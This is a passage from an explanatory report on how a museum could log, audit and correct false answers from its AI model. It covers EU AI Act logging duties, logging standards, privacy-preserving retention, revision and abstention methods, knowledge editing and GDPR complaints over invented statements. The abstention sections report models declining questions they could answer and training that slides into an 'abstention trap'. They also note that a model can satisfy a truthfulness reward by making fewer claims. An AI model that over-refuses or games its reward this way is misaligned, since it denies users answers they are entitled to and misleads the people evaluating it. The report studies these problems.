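An auditor can still check the claims in written reasoning. If the reasoning includes the statement "the leaflet gives 1887" but the stored leaflet gives 1878, the auditor knows that this part of the explanation is false. The museum should therefore keep the reasoning with the output and treat its statements as further claims to check. The record should also note whether the text is the full reasoning or a summary, since some suppliers provide only a summary.

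### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems, which include systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and some systems inside regulated products. An assistant that answers visitors' questions about a bridge would normally not count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

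| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The six-month minimum does not apply if other EU or national law sets a different period, and Articles 19 and 26(6) both mention data protection law in particular.

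None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. One reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties apply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains.

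Article 12 of the EU AI Act concerns the safety and oversight of a system more than the truth of its statements. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, lists three purposes for the logs: helping to identify risks or major changes to the system, letting the provider monitor it after sale, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. The Act sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

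A log could therefore comply with Article 12 and still be useless for tracing a false birth date. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability as requiring logs to give "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if the provider or an authority can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An assistant can meet both conditions while giving visitors false answers.

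### Standards for the contents of a log

The same draft lets each provider decide how much traceability its system needs, based on the possible harm. If the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify it and trace its cause. This rule is stricter than a fixed six-month period when harm takes years to appear, as it might if a hiring system wrongly rejected applicants.

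CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European version of an international draft, covers the design of logging systems in more detail. It defines auditability as the ability to collect the evidence needed for an audit and make it available. Events that can trigger a log entry include user requests and their outcomes, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, changes in a model's behavior over time and human intervention.

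VDE's summary of the draft lists error codes, severity levels, failed operations and recovery attempts among the things to log. These help when software crashes. But when the assistant gives the wrong birthday, every component may have worked normally, and no error code appears. The museum would need to add the contents of the sample record itself.

The international draft also says that logging can slow a system down and add to its cost. Its introduction says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This is a reason for the museum to try reconstructing a few answers during the first month, while it can still add a missing field.

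Neither standard was final by mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. In July, Luxembourg's government still listed both as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk deadline. Following it won't bring any legal advantage until the European Commission has reviewed it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that passes this review gains a "presumption of conformity" once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. If publication or the review runs late, companies may have to design their logs without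 that assurance.

OpenTelemetry's field names have no legal force, but they are closer to what a factual audit needs. There are fields for both model names, temperature, seed, the prompt, hidden instructions, tool definitions and output, but the last four are opt-in. An organization that accepts the defaults may therefore log the time, the model and the number of tokens in each answer, but not the answer itself.

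OpenTelemetry's conventions may also change. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The museum should record which version of the field names it used so that a later auditor can interpret old logs.

### The privacy case against keeping conversations

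OpenTelemetry makes recording the prompt and output optional, partly because they are likely to contain personal information. Even a museum visitor might mention a grandfather who was injured while building the bridge, or a disability that affects which entrance to use. Most visitors don't expect the museum to keep these details permanently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires.

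Stored conversations can leak, and others can demand them for purposes the museum never intended. In May 2025, the US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. The order to keep new logs ended that September. In November, the court told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. An organization can't hand over data it has already deleted.

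The museum can keep records for a limited time. With 10,000 conversations a year, deleting each one after 90 days would leave about 2,500 on file at any moment. The museum would have no record to check if a visitor complained later, so it should base the period on how quickly complaints usually arrive. VDE's summary of the international draft also advises against keeping every log indefinitely.

The museum could also keep a random 5% of conversations, or 500 a year. That may be enough to estimate an error rate, but the museum would have only a 5% chance of having the record for any particular complaint. To estimate an error rate with less risk to privacy, the auditor can ask test questions, which contain no visitor's information, and keep complete records of the answers.

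Removing names can destroy information needed to check an answer and still leave people identifiable. If software replaces every name with "[person]", the stored question becomes "When was [person] born?", and nobody can judge the answer. The software would have to keep Elin Marsh's name while removing the visitor's. It would also have to detect phrases such as "the only dentist in town", which can identify someone without a name.

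Deletion can also conflict with the hash chain. If the museum deletes the text of record 40, an auditor can no longer calculate h₄₀ from it. The solution is to build the chain from a separate hash of each record. The software adds a long random number, sₙ, to the record and calculates

dₙ = H(sₙ, rₙ)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, dₙ)

The museum can then delete the conversation and its random number but keep dₙ, and an auditor can still check the rest of the chain. Without the random number, someone could guess a short conversation, hash the guess and see whether it matched dₙ. After deletion, the chain still shows that a record existed, but nobody can use it to find out what the visitor asked.

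Visitors could also choose some of the conversations to keep. A "keep this answer" button would let someone who doubts the steel bridge story save that conversation for a year, while the museum deleted the others after 90 days. But the experiments on verification suggest that many visitors won't doubt a fluent answer, so the button would save few of the errors they miss.

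## Correcting errors and confirming the correction

Once the museum has traced a false answer, it can amend that answer, make the assistant decline to answer similar questions, correct the documents or instructions behind the answer, or change the model. Each option affects more future answers than the one before it, including answers that were already right.

| Remedy | Errors it suits | Main cost | How it fails |
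|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the answer | A false claim in a text that people will keep reading | A check of every answer | The next visitor gets the same error |
| Make the assistant abstain | Guesses about facts that no available source settles | Some right answers disappear too | A model that is confident in a popular falsehood still answers |
| Repair documents or instructions | Errors that come from a leaflet, a gap in the collection or a badly worded rule | Staff time and research | The search misses the new passage, or the model ignores it |
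| Change the model | Errors on many subjects that come from training | Labeled data, computing and a new audit | Related facts stay wrong, or unrelated facts change |

The three false claims in the museum's answer need different repairs. The curator has already withdrawn leaflet 7, which contained the steel bridge story in claim 3. But the model's training data probably contains the story too, so the museum should add a short document that names the earlier bridge and states that the story is false.

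For claim 4, the museum can add Marsh's correct birth date to the collection. It can't research every local worker, so the assistant should abstain when the collection has no birth date for someone. The invented book in claim 5 may have come from the instruction "Always name a source". The museum can change this to "Name a source only if it is among the retrieved passages" and have the software remove any other title. The museum rents the model, so it can't change the model itself.

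### Checking and revising an answer

Many automatic methods for correcting answers follow RARR, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their program writes questions about a finished answer, searches for evidence on each one, and edits the parts that disagree with what it finds. Chain-of-Verification, published by Dhuliawala and colleagues in 2023, needs no search. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them separately, and then rewrites the draft. In the stronger versions, the model answers the questions without the draft in its context, so it can't copy mistakes from it. It still relies on what it learned in training, so it would probably repeat the steel bridge story.

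Newer methods keep this outline and change individual steps. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) hides the doubtful words, retrieves similar sentences as evidence and has a model fill in the gap, so the model doesn't see the wrong date when it writes the new one. *FastDC* (2026) speeds up the rewriting. In its example, an answer says a museum opened in 1997, but the evidence says 1998. The software proposes the old wording a few words at a time, and the model replaces "1997" but accepts the words after it. This saves time but doesn't protect true claims, because the software keeps an old word only if the model would have generated it anyway.

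The methods differ most in what they do when the search finds nothing. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) edits a fact only if the evidence conflicts with it. The invented history from 1962 would stay in the text, because a search is unlikely to find a page saying that the book doesn't exist. The revision prompt in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) is stricter, requiring the model to correct a flagged claim that contradicts the input, keep one that the input supports, and delete one that it can neither verify nor replace. The deletion rule would remove the invented book. The model may not add facts or change other claims, except to keep the text coherent.

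*CounterRefine* (2026) makes the model cite a piece of evidence for each revision. If the new answer is a date or a number, at least one year, month or figure from it must also appear in that evidence. Otherwise the software keeps the original answer. This blocks revisions with no basis at all, but "14 May 1851" could pass even if the cited evidence mentions only 1851.

### Damage to true claims

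Revision can also damage correct parts of an answer. When the program in *FactCorrector* (2026) revised long answers, it corrected 67.4% of the false claims and left 26.4% insufficiently corrected. But it preserved only 60.9% of the true claims and lost 27.7%. The remaining true claims were partly preserved or couldn't be classified.

The program may have deleted a claim that didn't survive rather than made it false, so the figures measure lost detail better than they measure new errors. They also show that relatively few new errors would cancel the benefit of revision. Suppose 9.3% of claims are false, as in the museum's earlier audit, and revision corrects 67.4% of them. The error rate falls by about 6.3 percentage points. If a quarter of the true claims that didn't survive had become false, the rate would rise by the same amount.

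The museum should therefore revise only claims that have failed a check and compare the old and new text claim by claim. The wording of the revision prompt also matters, because it can encourage the model to add new claims that nobody has checked. For example, one prompt in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) has the model add missing details from retrieved text "to make the answer more plausible".

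Revision also works much better on recoverable errors than on those a model makes under every wording.

### Repairing claims that contradict each other

Checking claims one at a time can miss a contradiction between them. Suppose the assistant writes that Marsh was born in 1851, that the bridge opened in 1887 and that Marsh was 30 when it opened. These three statements can't all be true, even though any two of them are consistent.

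He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, describe a program called QXR that finds and repairs such conflicts:

1. A language model judges whether all the claims in a set can be true together.
2. If they can't, the program repeatedly splits the set to find a minimal conflict, a group that becomes consistent if any one claim is removed. It keeps the other half in view when a conflict spans the split.
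3. It deletes a small number of claims so that every conflict it has found loses at least one.
4. It repeats the process until the model finds no more contradictions.

The number of judgments needed is roughly proportional to k log n, where k is the size of the conflict and n the number of claims. For a conflict of three claims among 64, that is on the order of 18 judgments (using base-2 logarithms), compared with 41,664 for testing every group of three. In tests on fact-checking data and conflicting retrieved passages, QXR kept substantially more valid claims than a model that judged the whole set at once.

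Deleting as few claims as possible makes the set consistent but not necessarily true. In the example, deleting the opening year resolves the contradiction as well as deleting Marsh's age does. The rule can also keep a false claim because many sources repeat it. If nine pages list the town's bridge as the country's first steel bridge and one register entry lists an earlier one, the smallest deletion removes the register entry. The museum should use such a program to find contradictions and then let a person decide which claim to remove.

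### Making a model abstain

The easiest way to get a model to decline more questions is to ask it to in the hidden instructions. In a small test of three older models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering questions they should have declined. GPT-3.5 Turbo still had an error rate of 6% by this measure. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

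Developers can instead train a model to abstain through reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends largely on the scoring rule. If a right answer gets 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 30% likely to be right. The same reasoning applies to scoring with a stated penalty, but here the rule is used to train the model.

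*KARL* (2026) describes how two reward schemes fail in opposite ways. When only right answers earned a reward, the model became more accurate but stopped abstaining, and many of its answers were still false. A fixed reward for abstaining could make the model abstain too often. The training method samples several answers to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions always scored highest. The model could then fall into an "abstention trap", in which every sample is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

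*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining can considerably reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) measured the loss of right answers in models that search before answering. The researchers mixed different shares of unanswerable questions into the training data. The last column shows what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

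| Unanswerable questions in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.2% | 0.5% | 52.3% |
| 10% | 48.3% | 6.0% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 42.5% | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 52.2% | 17.3% |

Going from 10% to 20% removed three wrong answers for every right answer lost. Going from 20% to 30% removed fewer wrong answers than right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the 20% version is the best of the four. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the 30% version is better, although a model that never answered would be better still.

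Long answers need a different reward because they mix true and false claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) began with Qwen3-8B, a small model that got 61.9% of claims in long answers and 60.6% of short answers wrong. Rewarding the model for its VeriScore, the share of claims that search results support, lowered these error rates by 21.3 and 18.3 points. But training was unstable because the score depended on writing style and the checker made mistakes. An all-or-nothing reward, based on checking the answer against retrieved documents, reduced errors more consistently.

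A model can satisfy either reward more easily by making fewer claims, so an auditor should count supported claims as well as false ones. *TruthRL* (2025) notes that one method it examined reduced false answers but also substantially reduced the number of questions answered.

Some developers train models to state their confidence instead of abstaining. One rule listed in *TruthRL* gives an answer the reward

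r = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. The model always answers, so the rule doesn't turn any false answer into an abstention. The museum's software could do that, by withholding answers below a chosen level of confidence.

### Editing one fact inside a model

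Knowledge editing changes some of a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer about one fact, without retraining the whole model. A good edit also updates the facts that depend on that one and leaves others unchanged. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who changes teams. The edit should also update facts that depend on the team, but not the athlete's nationality.

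RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests for both kinds of side effect. *SUIT* (2025) used it to compare three editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects. In the table's examples, a developer has corrected Elin Marsh's birthplace from Sweden to the town.

| What the test covers | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Which engineer was born in the town? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
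| Facts about the new answer | Which river runs through Marsh's birthplace? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Where was the bridge's designer born? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | Where was E. Marsh born? | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Other answers that should remain | After an edit adds a bridge to Marsh's works, are the others still there? | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject | What did Marsh design? | 22% | 60% | 50% |

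With the two better methods, the model gives the new birthplace when Marsh is referred to by another name, but it usually fails to infer what follows from the change. The perfect scores may be easy to achieve, since *PropMEND* (2025) points out that a model can answer some questions by copying the edited fact. The model gave only 50% to 60% of the other facts about the subject correctly.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that RippleEdits tests the side effects of an edit only if the edit itself worked, so two methods' scores may be based on different questions. In that paper's tests, the number of edits that counted ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100. The zeros in the table may also come from a small number of questions.

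Edits can also disturb facts that seem unrelated to the subject. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) attributes this to how close together the facts lie in the model's internal representation. A tester can't list these facts by thinking about Marsh, so testing only related questions would miss them.

Putting the new fact in the prompt is usually safer than changing the model's parameters. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of earlier research, methods that change parameters scored below 50% on the RippleEdits benchmark, and methods that supply the fact in the prompt did better. The museum uses a similar method when it adds a corrected document to its collection, and it can remove a document more easily than it can reverse an edit to the model.

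### Confirming that the correction worked

A single right answer after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a model gets many questions wrong only some of the time. Suppose a model failed 40 questions during an audit, of which it fails 20 every time and 20 half the time. If the auditor asked all 40 again without changing the model, it would answer about 10 correctly, and a quarter of the errors would seem to have been fixed. The auditor should therefore retest the failed questions on the old version as well as the new one.

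A full confirmation has four parts:

1. **Repeat the failed question under several wordings.** If the auditor uses ten wordings three times each and every answer is right, the remaining error rate for such wordings is probably below about 10%. For an error that originally appeared in one answer out of ten, the auditor needs 29 right answers in a row, because an unrepaired assistant would produce 28 by luck slightly more than 5% of the time.
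2. **Test neighboring facts.** After the steel bridge repair, the assistant should be able to name the earlier bridge and should answer "no" when a visitor asks whether the town's bridge was first. It should still give 1887 as the opening year and Marsh as the designer. The direct question about the old answer matters because a model can give the new fact and still accept the old one.
3. **Repeat the original audit on fresh questions.** The museum may have adjusted its instructions until the old questions passed, so those questions no longer represent what visitors ask.
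4. **Ask the saved questions again after every change.** The auditor adds each corrected error to a permanent list and runs it whenever the model name in the records changes. A monthly run also helps, since search results and the supplier's servers can change without a new model name.

The fresh audit is better for detecting harm from a correction than for confirming that the correction worked. Suppose the error rate falls from 9.3% to 6%, with 400 independent claims checked each time. The fall is 3.3 points with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so it could be due to chance. A rise in abstentions from 5% to 20% would be obvious, however, and could mean that a new instruction makes the assistant decline questions it used to answer correctly.

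The auditor should also test whether the right answer depends on the new document. If the museum removes that document from a test copy of the collection and the steel bridge story returns, the model still makes the error without it. The repair is acceptable, but the story may reappear whenever the search misses the document.

### People who have already read the false answer

Repairing the assistant does not correct what it has already told visitors. The museum can search its stored records for answers containing the error, but it may find only some of them. If 1% of its 10,000 yearly conversations included the steel bridge claim, about 100 people saw it in the past year. If the museum deletes records after 90 days, only about 25 of those conversations are still on file. The museum probably has no contact details for visitors who used the lobby window.

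A public notice is then the only way to reach most of them. It should identify the false claim, give the correct fact with its source, and list the dates on which the assistant gave the wrong answer. The museum can post it in the chat window and on its website, and print it in the next edition of the leaflet. A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes is not enough, because it doesn't identify which answer was wrong. For claim 5, the notice should state that the book doesn't exist, so that nobody looks for it.

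### The right to rectification

Article 16 of the EU's GDPR, reproduced in privacy-regulation.eu's *Article 16 EU GDPR "Right to rectification"*, entitles people to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected "without undue delay". The controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data, must make the correction. ISW Legal's *Article 19 Notification obligation* explains that the controller must also inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, so Elin Marsh's descendants couldn't use it to correct her birth date, but a living curator could use it to correct errors about themselves.

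Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to invented statements. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that whether a false statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*, the EU's highest court ruled in Deldits that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which an organization collected it. An AI company could argue that its purpose is to generate likely text, and a complainant could reply that people use chatbots to learn facts.

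The first of two prominent complaints against OpenAI concerns a birth date, as in claim 4. Max Schrems, founder of the Vienna privacy organization noyb, asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a false date of birth for him. According to the complaint described by Fortune (2024), OpenAI replied that this was impossible. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* (heise online) reports that the company could only block certain prompts. Blocking is a form of abstention and can hide true information along with the false date.

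noyb filed that complaint in Austria in April 2024. Austria's regulator decided that the case wasn't for it alone, and by January 2025 it had reached a complaints unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In late October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed it as pending.

The other, much more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer did have his hometown and the number of his sons right. noyb (2025) asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing Holmen's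 data and suggested a fine. Ireland's regulator has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026.

ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, which noyb attributes to web search. Search may be supplying better information while the model itself still tends to invent the story. Only a test with search turned off, which works like the test with a removed document, could show whether it does.

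OpenAI still doesn't guarantee corrections. In 2024, a European taskforce noted that OpenAI encouraged people to ask for their data to be erased when correction wasn't technically feasible, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

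One technical obstacle to correcting errors about a person is that training data may not be indexed by person. In a complaint that ended in a settlement, a person in the Netherlands had asked for all the personal data OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data has no such index, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). OpenAI could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but found no match for this person's. It also agreed to filter the person's verified details out of future training. However, the case concerned access to data, not a false statement, and filtering can't remove a story that the model invented.

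Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI didn't settle the question either. The law firm ADVANT Nctm did not list accuracy among the alleged breaches, and PPC Land reports that a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on a procedural point.

German courts have moved faster, in cases about who is responsible for false statements. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for falsely claiming that an association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). Another court ordered Google to remove false AI-generated statements and rejected the defense that Google warns users about errors, according to the records managers' association RIMPA (2026). That ruling was still open to appeal.

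The case closest to the museum's involves a company whose chatbot credited its managing directors with specialist titles they didn't hold. The court held the company responsible and said this would be so even if it had given the chatbot only correct data, according to the law firm CMS. A museum could therefore be liable for a false statement about a living person even if all its leaflets were right. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because the legal questions are new.
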